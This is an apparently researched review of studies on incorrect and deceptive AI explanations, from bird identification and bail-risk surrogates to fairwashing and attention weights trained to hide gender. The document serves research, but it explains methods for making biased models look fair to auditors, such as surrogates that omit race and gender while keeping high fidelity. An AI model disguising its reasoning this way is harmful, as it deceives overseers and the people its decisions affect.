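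| | Explanation fits the AI's answer | Explanation does not fit the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice: the AI calls a Nashville warbler a Nashville warbler | Pictures of Nashville warblers | Pictures of three other species |
| Wrong advice: the AI calls a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler | Pictures of orange-crowned warblers | Pictures of Tennessee warblers |

The top right cell is the most useful because the advice there is correct, so if people do worse than in the top left cell, the explanation must be responsible. Researchers have also studied this cell the least. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, sorted earlier studies into such a table and found only three with correct advice and incorrect explanations, compared with ten in each of the cells with correct explanations.

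A "wrong" explanation in these studies is usually one that doesn't fit the answer or the facts, which is different from being unfaithful to the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that a model can learn a spurious pattern, so an explanation that accurately reports the pattern can still be wrong about the task. The "wrong" pictures in the bottom right cell could even help someone correct the AI, because they show the bird's true species.

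The experiments below all date from 2023 or later, after the classic studies, but they test the same kind of system, which presents a finished answer with a short reason beside it. Only Spitzer and colleagues report using a large language model to write the explanations.

### Turning down good advice

The bird example comes from *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), which tested all four combinations in one experiment. Its 136 participants, many of them birdwatchers, each identified 12 birds, three for each combination, first alone and then with the AI's advice. About half saw similar pictures as explanations, and the others read a one-sentence description written by a neural network built to describe birds. An incorrect sentence might describe a yellow-billed cuckoo as having black wings.

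When people had named the wrong bird and the AI had named the right one, they switched to its answer more often if the explanation was correct. The explanation's correctness mattered more for the 53 less knowledgeable participants than for the 83 experts (p = 0.05 for descriptions and 0.03 for pictures). Experts can probably recognise a correct answer even when the explanation is wrong.

When the advice was wrong, whether a description fitted made no measurable difference. Whether a picture fitted did make a difference, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The regression coefficient implies that a fitting picture made people more likely to abandon a correct identification, while the accompanying text states the opposite.

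Morrison and colleagues did not test advice without an explanation, so they can't tell whether correct explanations made people more likely to choose the right answer or wrong ones made them less likely to. A follow-up, *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), reports the same number of participants, 136, so it is probably not an independent replication.

Spitzer and colleagues did include an advice-only group. They recruited 186 people in the United States online and kept 160 after exclusions. Participants classified pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After a six-picture test, they classified 12 more buildings in one of four groups of 40. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's answer, one saw the answer with a correct explanation, and one saw it with an incorrect explanation. The answer was always right. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation. For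 the incorrect ones, the researchers told it to mislead the reader by using features visible in the picture. Finally, everyone classified six new buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

| Group averages | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy after the AI was removed | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
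| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

During the task, people with incorrect explanations were significantly less accurate than people with correct ones (p = 0.021). But people with incorrect explanations did only 1.9 points worse than people who saw no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.293). The experiment is therefore good evidence that incorrect explanations are worse than correct ones, but not that they are worse than no explanation.

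Because the AI was always right, participants who had its help made mistakes only when they rejected its advice. Those given incorrect explanations did this most often. Rejecting correct advice is underreliance, though Spitzer and colleagues take this result as a sign of overreliance. The usual worry is that explanations make people agree too readily, but here the incorrect ones seem to have had the opposite effect.

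Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, use the term "XAI halo effect" for the harm done when a bad explanation makes people wary of good advice and they discard it. They gave 22 master's students in artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles, with four possible answers each, and a mock-up of ChatGPT that offered prepared answers and explanations. Thirteen of the answers were right, and six of those came with a misleading explanation. In one puzzle, which asked for the odd word out, the mock-up gave the correct answer, "flowers", but its explanation was that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

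Students were much less accurate on the puzzles with misleading explanations than on those with good ones (p < 0.001). A randomly chosen score from the good-explanation condition would be higher than one from the misleading condition about 79% of the time. Students' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.086).

Cabitza and colleagues explain this result inconsistently. They define the halo effect as discarding good advice, but also suggest that students were so satisfied with the explanations that they failed to check the advice. A student who accepted the advice without checking would have been right, so the mistakes must have come from choosing a different answer, perhaps because the stated reason looked weak or suggested another option. The experiment did not record which of these happened.

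The study is also very small, and it had no condition without explanations. The two conditions used different puzzles, so the six with misleading explanations might have been harder. Cabitza and colleagues report that they were easier, which would make the true effect larger. The finding that weaker students suffered more (p = 0.04) is even less secure, because the researchers identified the weaker students by their accuracy in the same experiment.

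### What people learned

People who rely on an AI may later have to work without it. If they believed its wrong explanations, those explanations could still harm their work. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this happened and call it a misinformation effect, borrowing psychologists' term for the way false information can distort memory.

Their accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. On the final test, the group that had seen incorrect explanations scored 9.2 points below the group that had seen correct ones. After correction for multiple comparisons, the one-sided test gives p = 0.085, which the researchers count as significant at their threshold of 0.1. The difference between the incorrect-explanation group and the answer-only group was 2.1 points (p = 0.356).

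Most of the 9.2-point gap in final scores seems to have existed from the start. Between the first test and the last, the answer-only and correct-explanation groups improved by the same amount, and the incorrect-explanation group improved by only 2.5 points less (p = 0.97). The correct-explanation group must therefore have started about 6.7 points ahead of the incorrect-explanation group. Differences of this size can arise by chance in groups of 40, and the groups' first scores did not differ significantly, but comparing only the final scores overstates the explanations' effect. The initial difference may also have contributed to the gap during the task.

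All groups were less accurate on the final test than during the task. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the decline in the groups that had used the AI to lost knowledge. But accuracy also fell by 9.6 points in the group that never had AI, so the last pictures may have been harder or people may have been tired.

The written descriptions of the styles are better evidence of harm. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 7.8 points lower than people who had seen only the answers (p = 0.046). This suggests that they had learned some false ideas about the styles, even though they classified new buildings about equally well. A person can learn what Art Deco looks like from 12 correctly labelled pictures and still repeat a wrong account of what defines it. However, the descriptions were graded by a language model, and the researchers acknowledge that such graders can be biased. The group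 with incorrect explanations also did not score significantly lower than the group with correct ones (p = 0.104) or the group without AI (p = 0.241).

The session took about 15 minutes, and explanations in the incorrect condition were always wrong. A real system would mix correct and incorrect explanations, which might make the incorrect ones harder to notice. Participants could also open a correct description of the three styles during the main task, which may have reduced the harm from incorrect explanations.

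Baer and colleagues studied whether people come to understand the AI itself. They object that the three earlier experiments measured how well people did the task with or after the AI's help, which may reflect how much they relied on the AI rather than how well they understood it. In their own preregistered experiment, 200 people tried to predict how a simulated AI would label wavy curves. The label depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heat map to find the stretch that mattered.

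The researchers shifted the heat map sideways by a different amount for each group, so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. The experiment therefore directly tests faithfulness, because a shifted map is wrong about which part of the curve the AI based its decision on. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's label after each one, and then predicted the labels of 20 more.

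| Share of the heat map on the right stretch | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (chance: 50%) | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| People who described the AI's rule correctly | 14 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 48 |

People were already close to guessing at 70%, and they did about as badly at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So people can still learn almost nothing about the model from a map that is mostly right, which is a reason to be careful with high but imperfect faithfulness scores.

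Participants were poor judges of what they had learned. When the maps were 55% correct, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the maps were fully correct. Ratings of understanding were related to accurate prediction only when the maps were fully correct, and even then only modestly.

Even perfect heat maps did not ensure that people understood the rule. Only 23 of the 51 people who saw them predicted at least 80% of the labels, and 11 of those 23 described the wrong rule or none at all. Every group had a heat map, so Baer and colleagues cannot say whether the inaccurate maps misled people or merely failed to inform them. The simulated AI was also always right, so an explanation that was right about the model was right about the task too.

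### Persuasive reasons for unreliable advice

In the bird experiment, people followed correct advice less often when the explanation did not fit it than when it did, but the mismatch was often obvious. An explanation designed to support whatever the system predicts should be harder to reject, especially if people can't judge the prediction themselves.

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues tested this in *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) with 162 people, recruited mainly through professional networks and a university newsletter. Participants predicted whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. They then saw the prediction of a system called SAL3 and could change their answer. SAL3 was a random classifier, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right exactly half the time.

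A simple algorithm, not a language model, wrote the explanations. It searched past data for similar cases and, if at least 60% of them matched the prediction, reported that percentage. For example, one explanation stated that 86.36% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. If fewer than 60% matched, the algorithm left out the percentage and listed facts that supposedly would have changed the prediction if they had been different. The percentages were real, but they had nothing to do with how SAL3 made its predictions.

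When people initially disagreed with SAL3, the odds that they switched to its answer were 2.18 times as high with an explanation as without one (95% interval 1.04 to 4.56). People who saw an explanation were also more confident in their final answers and more likely to say they trusted the system. The size of the effect on switching is fairly uncertain, since the interval runs from almost no increase in the odds to more than four times the odds.

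These results show that explanations can increase reliance on a system that does no better than chance. They do not show whether people made more mistakes, because the researchers did not separate the switches made when SAL3 was right from those made when it was wrong. The explanations may have helped a little. SAL3 was right in four of the six cases that came with a percentage and in two of the other six. Someone who accepted its advice when it came with a percentage and rejected it otherwise would have been right in eight of the 12 cases.

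The experiment also had no group that saw genuine explanations, so it is unclear whether those would have been less persuasive. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations matter most when a task is hard to assess. This is plausible, but they could not test it because all their tasks were hard. Their experiment is also difficult to place in the two-by-two table. Spitzer and colleagues list it under wrong advice with correct explanations, although its title describes the explanations as misleading.

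Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, wrote deceptive explanations for bad advice. They started from widely accepted findings that people like explanations that are selective, contrast one option with another, leave out probabilities and sound like conversation, then worked out how a dishonest designer could exploit each preference. Fifty people recruited online chose driving routes on a map that showed the time for each route. They then saw a recommendation, typically for a longer route, and chose again. A shop owner might pay for such a system to send traffic past the shop.

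| Explanation | How often people changed route |
|---|---|
| Long, true but uninformative text about traffic and distances | Over 43% |
| Comparison with slower routes only | Over 43% |
| General formulas for travel time | 15% |
| Flattery about the driver's good taste | 18% |
| Table ranking the routes by speed, with no explicit explanation | 10.7% |

Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their route at least once, and 44 wanted one of the systems in their own car. The first two explanations were by far the most persuasive, and neither had to contain a false statement. Comparing a route only with slower ones hides the better options. The long text may have persuaded people by overwhelming them with information. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the apartment formula overwhelmed people in the same way.

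However, the comparison with the table does not isolate the effect of the explanations. The table gave people no argument for accepting the recommended route, but it also gave them a better reason to reject it, since ranking the routes by speed made it obvious that this one was slow. The routes were also imaginary, so participants lost no time by choosing a slower one.

Masters and colleagues present the experiment as a warning that explanations can follow good practice and still deceive. The selective comparison supports this well, because people like contrasts and this one led many of them to a worse route. The long text and the formulas are poor examples, because they did the opposite of what the accepted findings recommend. Flattery followed the advice to be conversational, but it persuaded people less than half as often as the comparison did.

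## Law students judging a biased bail model by its explanation

Masters and colleagues' deceptive explanations each promoted one bad route. A deceptive explanation can also persuade people to approve a whole model they would reject if they saw how it worked. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020, first posted in 2019) built such explanations and tested them on law students.

The model used race and gender to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Only 9.1% of the students who saw the model's own rules would have deployed it, compared with 88% of those who saw a surrogate that left out race and gender.

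### What counts as misleading

Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading if a user who sees only the explanation reaches the wrong verdict on whether to trust the model. O(E) is 1 if the user trusts the black box B after seeing the explanation E, and 0 if not. O*(B) is 1 if B deserves trust and 0 if not, so E is misleading when O(E) ≠ O*(B).

This definition also covers an explanation that puts people off a good model, although the study tested only the opposite mistake.

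To find the correct verdict, the researchers showed some of the students the model itself, so it had to be one that people could read. Their "black box" was a short set of rules, which they hid from the students who saw an explanation instead. No student judged both the model and an explanation of it, so the study compares the verdicts of different groups.

The researchers assumed that people judge a model mainly by the features in its explanation. People want to see some features (desired), object to others (prohibited) and don't mind about the rest. An explanation is "acceptable" if it includes the desired features and none of the prohibited ones. Under this theory, people will trust the model if its explanation is acceptable and has high enough fidelity.

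### Why perfect fidelity is no safeguard

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model in every case and still mislead. In their example, a desired feature x₁ and a prohibited feature x₂ always have the same value. The model predicts 1 whenever x₂ is zero or more, and the explanation predicts 1 whenever x₁ is zero or more. The two always agree, so fidelity is 100%. But the explanation leaves out the prohibited feature, which is the only one the model uses.

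Suppose that in one court's records every man has missed a court date and no woman has. On those records, a model that labels all men risky gives the same outputs as a rule that labels everyone with a missed date risky. The outputs would differ for a man who had never missed a date, but the records contain no such man. More records of the same kind would not reveal the difference, so an inspector would have to run the model on invented defendants.

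### When the features match only roughly

Real features rarely match so perfectly, so the researchers also give a more general condition. Let L(F, G) be the share of cases in which F and G give different outputs, so that the fidelity of E is 1 − L(E, B). A manipulator wants to explain a biased model B without revealing its prohibited features. The argument uses four other models:

- E is the best simple explanation of B, with no restriction on its features.
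- B₊ is the best acceptable substitute for B, and can be as complicated as necessary.
- E′ is the best simple explanation of B₊, again with no restriction on its features.
- E₊ is the best simple explanation of B₊ that is also acceptable. The manipulator shows this one to users.

The theorem states that users who judge as the theory assumes will trust B after seeing E₊ if

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

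L(E, B) is the error from describing B with simple rules at all. The restriction error, ε_R = L(B₊, B), is the error from giving up the prohibited features. It is small if the remaining features can stand in for them, as a postcode can sometimes stand in for race. The term ε_A = L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊) is the extra error from requiring the simple explanation of B₊ to be acceptable too. This should also be small, because B₊ does not use the prohibited features. ε₊ is the largest error that users will tolerate.

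The proof needs only one fact about disagreement. If two models disagree about a case, any third model must disagree with at least one of them, so L(F, G) ≤ L(F, H) + L(H, G). Three lines follow:

1. L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E₊, B₊) + ε_R
2. L(E₊, B₊) = L(E′, B₊) + ε_A ≤ L(E, B₊) + ε_A
3. L(E, B₊) ≤ L(E, B) + ε_R

Lines 1 and 3 apply the fact about disagreement. Line 2 holds because E′ is the best explanation of B₊, so E cannot be better. Substituting line 3 into line 2, and the result into line 1, gives L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A, which is at most ε₊ by assumption. The published proof gives ε_A the opposite sign and derives the inequality in the wrong direction, but the theorem is correct once both errors are fixed.

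Suppose the best unrestricted explanation is wrong about the model in 1% of cases, ε_R is 2% and ε_A is 1%. The acceptable explanation is then wrong in at most 1 + 4 + 1 = 6% of cases. Anyone satisfied with 90% fidelity would accept it.

The theorem cannot show how often real data meet this condition or whether people judge models by their features, so the researchers needed an experiment.

### The bail model and its surrogates

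The researchers had records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use and which it should leave out. All the students were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and 16 claimed in-depth knowledge. Race and gender were the clear choices to leave out. The top choices to use were whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether they had failed to appear in court.

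The researchers wrote the surrogates by adapting MUSE, a tool designed for honest use and introduced in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019). MUSE describes a black box with outer rules that divide people into groups and inner rules that give the prediction within each group. It searches many possible rules for a set that has high fidelity but is still short and clear.

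To make MUSE produce misleading explanations, the researchers removed every candidate rule that contained a prohibited feature and scored explanations higher for each desired feature they included. The search needs only the model's outputs, so a manipulator would not have to know how the model works.

Lakkaraju and Bastani built the biased model with the same software, fitting it to what the defendants had actually done. It was about 83% accurate on new cases. The rules they print for it treat African American defendants completely differently from everyone else. The model labels other defendants risky because of their criminal history. It ignores criminal history for African Americans, and labels a man risky if he does not pay rent, and a person of either gender risky if they live without a partner and did not go to college.

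The most deceptive surrogate looks much more like something a judge might use. It groups defendants by the seriousness of the current charge and the number of earlier arrests. It labels a defendant on a felony charge as risky if they have an earlier arrest and have missed a court date. It labels a defendant with several arrests who is now charged with a misdemeanour as risky if they have been in jail before. It agreed with the model in 98.2% of test cases.

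The remaining 1.8% could matter a lot. For example, the model labels as risky a 25-year-old African American man who has no criminal record, no children and a low wage, does not pay rent and is charged with a misdemeanour. The surrogate labels him not risky. Fidelity is an average over all defendants, so it can be high even if most of the disagreements concern the people the model treats worst. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not report fidelity separately by race.

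They also do not report how often the model's prediction would change if a defendant's race changed. If race affected few predictions, a surrogate could reach high fidelity without using any other feature as a proxy for race. The high fidelity therefore shows that the deception is possible with this model, but not that the correlations described in the theorem made it possible.

### What the students decided

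Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of three surrogates, chosen at random. The researchers asked, "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" Students answered yes or no, then gave their reasons. The counts in the last column are inferred from the percentages.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy | Likely count |
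|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% | 1 of 11 |
| Surrogate with all four features | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% | 1 of 10 |
| Surrogate with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% | 7 of 10 |
| Surrogate with only the desired features | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% | 8 of 9 |

The three surrogates had similar fidelity, so fidelity is unlikely to explain the differences between them. Students rejected the model when they saw race and gender in the rules, even alongside the features they wanted. Most accepted it when race and gender were missing. Their written reasons were also mainly about race and gender.

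The students judged reasonably from what they were shown. A model that worked like the last surrogate might have been worth considering, and nothing on the page showed that this one worked differently. In the dog-breed and census experiments, an attentive participant could sometimes find the fault in the explanation, but here the researchers had removed it.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

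The paper's main result is that the misleading surrogate made students 9.8 times more likely to trust the model. That figure matches 8 of 9 divided by 1 of 11. The inferred counts add up to 40, one short of the 41 students, but no other small numbers fit the percentages as well.

With groups this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for the share of students who said yes is about 0% to 41% for the model itself and 52% to 100% for the most deceptive surrogate. If one more of the 11 students who saw the model had said yes, the headline ratio would have been 4.9 instead of 9.8.

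The direction of the effect is much more certain. Fisher's exact test on the inferred counts gives p ≈ 0.001 for the difference between those two groups. Combining all four groups makes the evidence stronger. About 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender would have deployed the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who did not see them (p ≈ 0.00001).

Adding the desired features may have had no effect. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that it explains the rise from 70% to 88%, but that rise amounts to about one student (p ≈ 0.6).

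The design probably exaggerated the effect of race and gender. The same students had earlier marked which features on a list a model should not use, and this may have led them to look for those features in the main experiment. People without that exercise might have paid more attention to something else, such as the odd rule about paying rent.

A single yes/no question also cannot distinguish an enthusiastic yes from a reluctant one. The students had nothing at stake, and a court would presumably ask for more than one page of rules before adopting a model. The students only stated an intention, which is closer to trust than to reliance.

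The experiment also had no group that saw only the model's accuracy. The 9.8 figure compares the surrogate with full knowledge of the model, which the buyer of a secret model would not have. A buyer would more often choose between a model with an explanation and one without. If 70% of students would have deployed the model based on its accuracy alone, the surrogate would have hidden the problem without adding much trust.

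Before they answered, all the students read a notice that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes. Most still accepted the model when race and gender were missing from the explanation. The study had no group without the notice, though, so it may have made a few students more cautious. The notice was also so abstract that a student could fully understand it and still not realise that a model might use race when its explanation did not include it.

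### Letting users question the model

Lakkaraju and Bastani's main remedy is to let people question the model instead of giving them one fixed explanation. MUSE already lets a judge ask how the model treats defendants of different races. It then groups defendants by race, so the judge can compare the rules for each group and see that the model judges only African Americans by whether they pay rent.

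The researchers tried this with the six students who had not taken part in the main experiment. Only one (16.7%) trusted the model after exploring it. This is encouraging, but the exact 95% interval for that share is about 0 to 64%, and the researchers do not report assigning these students at random.

The students also had an advantage over most users, because they had already thought about which features a bail model should not use. Someone who does not suspect a problem with gender may never ask about it. A dishonest company could also make the tool block questions about race, or answer them using a surrogate model.

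Asking about race also puts race into the explanation. MUSE builds its groups from whatever features the user chooses, so it would divide defendants by race even if the model ignored race. The rules for each group might then be the same, but a user who rejects any explanation containing race could reject a fair model. The researchers did not test querying on a fair model, so it is unclear whether students understood the answers or just reacted to the word "race".

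Lakkaraju and colleagues had earlier found that people read MUSE's tailored explanations quickly and accurately. When asked about a model that diagnoses depression, participants who saw the standard rules answered 94.5% of the questions correctly and took 160 seconds per question. Another 11 people, who saw rules organised around the features in each question, answered 98.3% correctly and took 78 seconds per question. But the researchers had chosen those features to suit the questions, so participants did not have to work out what to ask.

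Lakkaraju and Bastani also suggest, but did not test, causal explanations, which would show what changes the model's output. In the invented court, changing a defendant's gender while keeping the missed court dates the same would reveal whether the model was using gender.

### Larger experiments on the same question

No one seems to have published a replication with the same rules and more law students, but several larger experiments have tested parts of the result.

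Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice a model's bias when it works through a feature correlated with gender. Their 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. The model used gender directly for some participants, and for others it used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. The explanations were bar charts that truthfully showed how much each feature had contributed.

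Participants who saw the chart showing gender were significantly more likely to recognise that the model was unfair than participants who saw no explanation. The chart showing university made no significant difference. It described the model faithfully, but most people did not connect university with gender. This supports Lakkaraju and Bastani's argument that a correlated feature can hide a bias, and shows that this can happen without deception.

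However, recognising the bias did not lead people to correct it. With either version of the model, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than those who saw none, so their decisions were less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the model's decisions. A law student who refuses to deploy a biased model might therefore still follow its advice in individual cases if a court deployed it.

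More specific warnings seem to help. After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. They told some people in the university groups which colleges were mostly for women, and gave the others a general example of how a model can discriminate through a correlated feature. Participants in the university groups that also saw explanations then became more aware of the unfairness and approved more women. No group went without a warning, so practice may account for part of the change. Still, a notice about what might be wrong with the model looks more promising than a general reminder that correlation is not causation.

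Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a model even cruder than the bail model. It predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting that everyone would pass.

The 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the model's help. The simplest version of the screen showed the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a line about who had developed the model. A fuller version added accuracy statistics. The fullest also included charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

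People who saw the fullest version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also rated their trust in it at 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people who saw the simplest version. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the simplest version raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the model's rule.

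This is better evidence than the bail study that information about respectable features can raise trust in a biased model. But the fullest version also contained more information of every kind, so the amount of information may have caused the higher trust. The effects on perceived fairness were also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Of the four questions about fairness and bias, the groups differed significantly only on the one about race.

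In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin measured how manipulated explanations affect people's decisions. They trained a neural network to predict how people respond to different explanations, then searched for explanations that would push people towards a chosen decision. The altered feature scores still had to support the AI's recommendation overall, but did not otherwise have to reflect how the AI worked.

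In one of Li and Yin's four tasks, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The explanations were designed to make people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Across the tasks, participants who saw manipulated explanations made significantly less fair decisions than those who saw ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations, although the AI gave both groups the same predictions. Most participants noticed nothing wrong with the explanations. The study therefore shows that manipulated explanations can affect people's reliance on a model as well as their stated trust in it.

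### Whether the list of features is the right thing to judge

Lakkaraju and Bastani treat a model as untrustworthy if it uses race or gender. Their proof suggests an objection. If a surrogate has perfect fidelity, replacing the model with it would change nobody's outcome. Anyone who rejects the model because of its effects on defendants should therefore reject the surrogate too, even though it contains only desired features.

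The features a model uses can still matter in themselves. US law, for example, forbids lenders from considering gender, whatever the outcome. The difference would also start to affect people if the model were used in a court where the correlations were weaker. But a model's error rates for each group are better evidence of whether it treats groups equally than a list of its features.

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) shows how unreliable the list can be. In the study, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI made stereotyped mistakes, labelling some female professors as teachers and some male teachers as professors. One group saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "research", and another saw them on words related to gender, such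 as "husband" or a pronoun. The highlights came from two different models, but the researchers chose biographies on which both models made the same predictions.

On a five-point scale, people who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.54, and people who saw job-related words rated it at 3.53, even though the two models had made the same stereotyped mistakes. As in the bail study, people judged fairness by the features they saw. This experiment was much larger, so it gives a more precise estimate of the effect.

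Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words overrode the AI only 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words. They did not become better at choosing which recommendations to override, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups.

Without explanations, the share of female professors whom people mistook for teachers was 19.3 points higher than the share of male professors. Gendered highlights reduced the gap to 9.7 points, but job-related highlights made it larger than it was with no highlights. The job-related highlights looked fair but made people's decisions less fair, even though Schoeffer and colleagues had not set out to deceive anyone and the model did use the highlighted words.

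A company could end up with misleading explanations simply by testing several and keeping the one users liked best. In the bail study, the surrogate that hid the most would have won such a test. A randomised study in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) found that choosing explanations by testing them on users tends to favour those that do little to expose wrongdoing.

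## Biased models made to look fair: substitute rule lists and altered word highlights

A company that keeps whichever explanation its users like best may mislead them by accident, but a company can also deliberately look for the explanation that makes a biased model seem fairest. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice and defined it as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. European law did not specify what a valid explanation must contain, which the researchers saw as a loophole for dishonest companies.

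Their experiments and a separate study of highlighted words show that such deception is technically possible, but there is much less evidence about how well it works on people.

### Choosing the fairest-looking surrogate

Many simple surrogate models can imitate the same black box about equally well. But they fail to match it on different cases, so some treat men and women more equally than others. The owner of a biased model can compare many surrogates and show an auditor the one that looks fairest among those that match the black box closely enough.

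Aïvodji and colleagues measured unfairness by the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in how often they get a particular prediction:

gap = |P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman)|

The gap is 0 if the model approves the same share of men and women. It does not take into account whether the decisions are correct, so a gap alone does not prove discrimination. In an invented example, a bank's model decides on loans for 100 men and 100 women:

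| Invented example | Men approved (of 100) | Women approved (of 100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 50 | 30 | 0.20 |
| The surrogate the bank shows | 45 | 35 | 0.10 |

Suppose the surrogate rejects five men whom the model approved and approves five women whom the model rejected. It agrees with the model about the other 190 people, so its fidelity is 95%, but its gap in approvals between men and women is only half as large as the model's.

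The surrogate looks fairer than the model only because it gives ten people a different outcome. If it matched the model for everyone, it would have the same gap. In the bail study, by contrast, a surrogate could match the model in every case and still hide the model's use of race by using correlated features instead.

Aïvodji and colleagues tried the idea on a model that predicts from US census data who earns more than $50,000, and on one that predicts from Florida criminal records who will reoffend. For each model, they had a program generate up to 600 rule lists, kept those whose gap was at most half the model's, and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

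| | Income, gap by gender | Reoffending, gap by race |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of the model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gap of the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the chosen rule list | 0.908 | 0.748 |

The income result is more worrying because that rule list disagrees with the model on one person in eleven, which many auditors might accept from a simple explanation. The other rule list disagrees on one defendant in four, so a careful auditor would have good reason to reject it.

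The researchers tested these rule lists with FairML, an auditing program that estimates how much each input matters to a model's output, and did not ask people to judge them. Gender was the second most important input to the income model but the least important to its rule list. On the criminal records, race ranked fifth for the original model and 13th for the rule list. Because FairML could detect the income model's use of gender, the deception would work only on an auditor who examined the rule list instead of the model.

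An auditor who has the model's decisions and knows each person's gender can also calculate the gap by counting. In Aïvodji and colleagues' scenario, a group of people complains about the decisions they received, so those decisions are available. Fairwashing is a greater danger when nobody can collect enough decisions to calculate the gap, or when an auditor accepts the explanation without calculating it.

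The researchers also generated explanations for individual complaints. For every woman in the income data whose unfavourable prediction they tried to explain, they found a rule list that gave her the same prediction and had no gap among people similar to her. This requirement is weak, because a rule that gave her and everyone similar to her the unfavourable prediction would meet it.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) strengthens the evidence for the general result with a larger set of experiments, covering four datasets, several kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness. The surrogates were rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs. Logistic regressions less than half as unfair as the black box still had fidelity above 92% on income, 96% on a bank's marketing data, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit-card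 defaults. Without the limit on unfairness, their fidelity was only slightly higher.

The reoffending data are the best evidence here, because the models' demographic parity gaps ranged from 0.24 to 0.28. The credit-card models had gaps of only 0.02 or 0.03, so halving them hid very little bias.

### Highlights that stopped showing gender

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues tested the explanations in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* on only three graduate students. They posted the paper in 2019 and published it in 2020 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

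Their explanations came from attention, a component of many neural networks for text. It gives each word a weight when the network combines the words into a prediction. The weights add up to 1, and researchers often highlight the words with the largest weights as the ones that mattered most to the prediction. Unlike a surrogate, these weights are part of the model, so they might seem harder to fake.

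The network predicted from short biographies whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men. The researchers made gender an even stronger clue by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. They then trained one network normally and another with a penalty for attention to gendered words such as "Ms." and "she".

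| | Attention on gendered words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Training with the penalty | 0.08% | 96.4% |
| Gendered words removed from the text | – | 93.3% |

The penalty almost eliminated attention to gendered words without lowering accuracy. A network that never saw those words was about three points less accurate, so the penalized network was almost certainly still using them.

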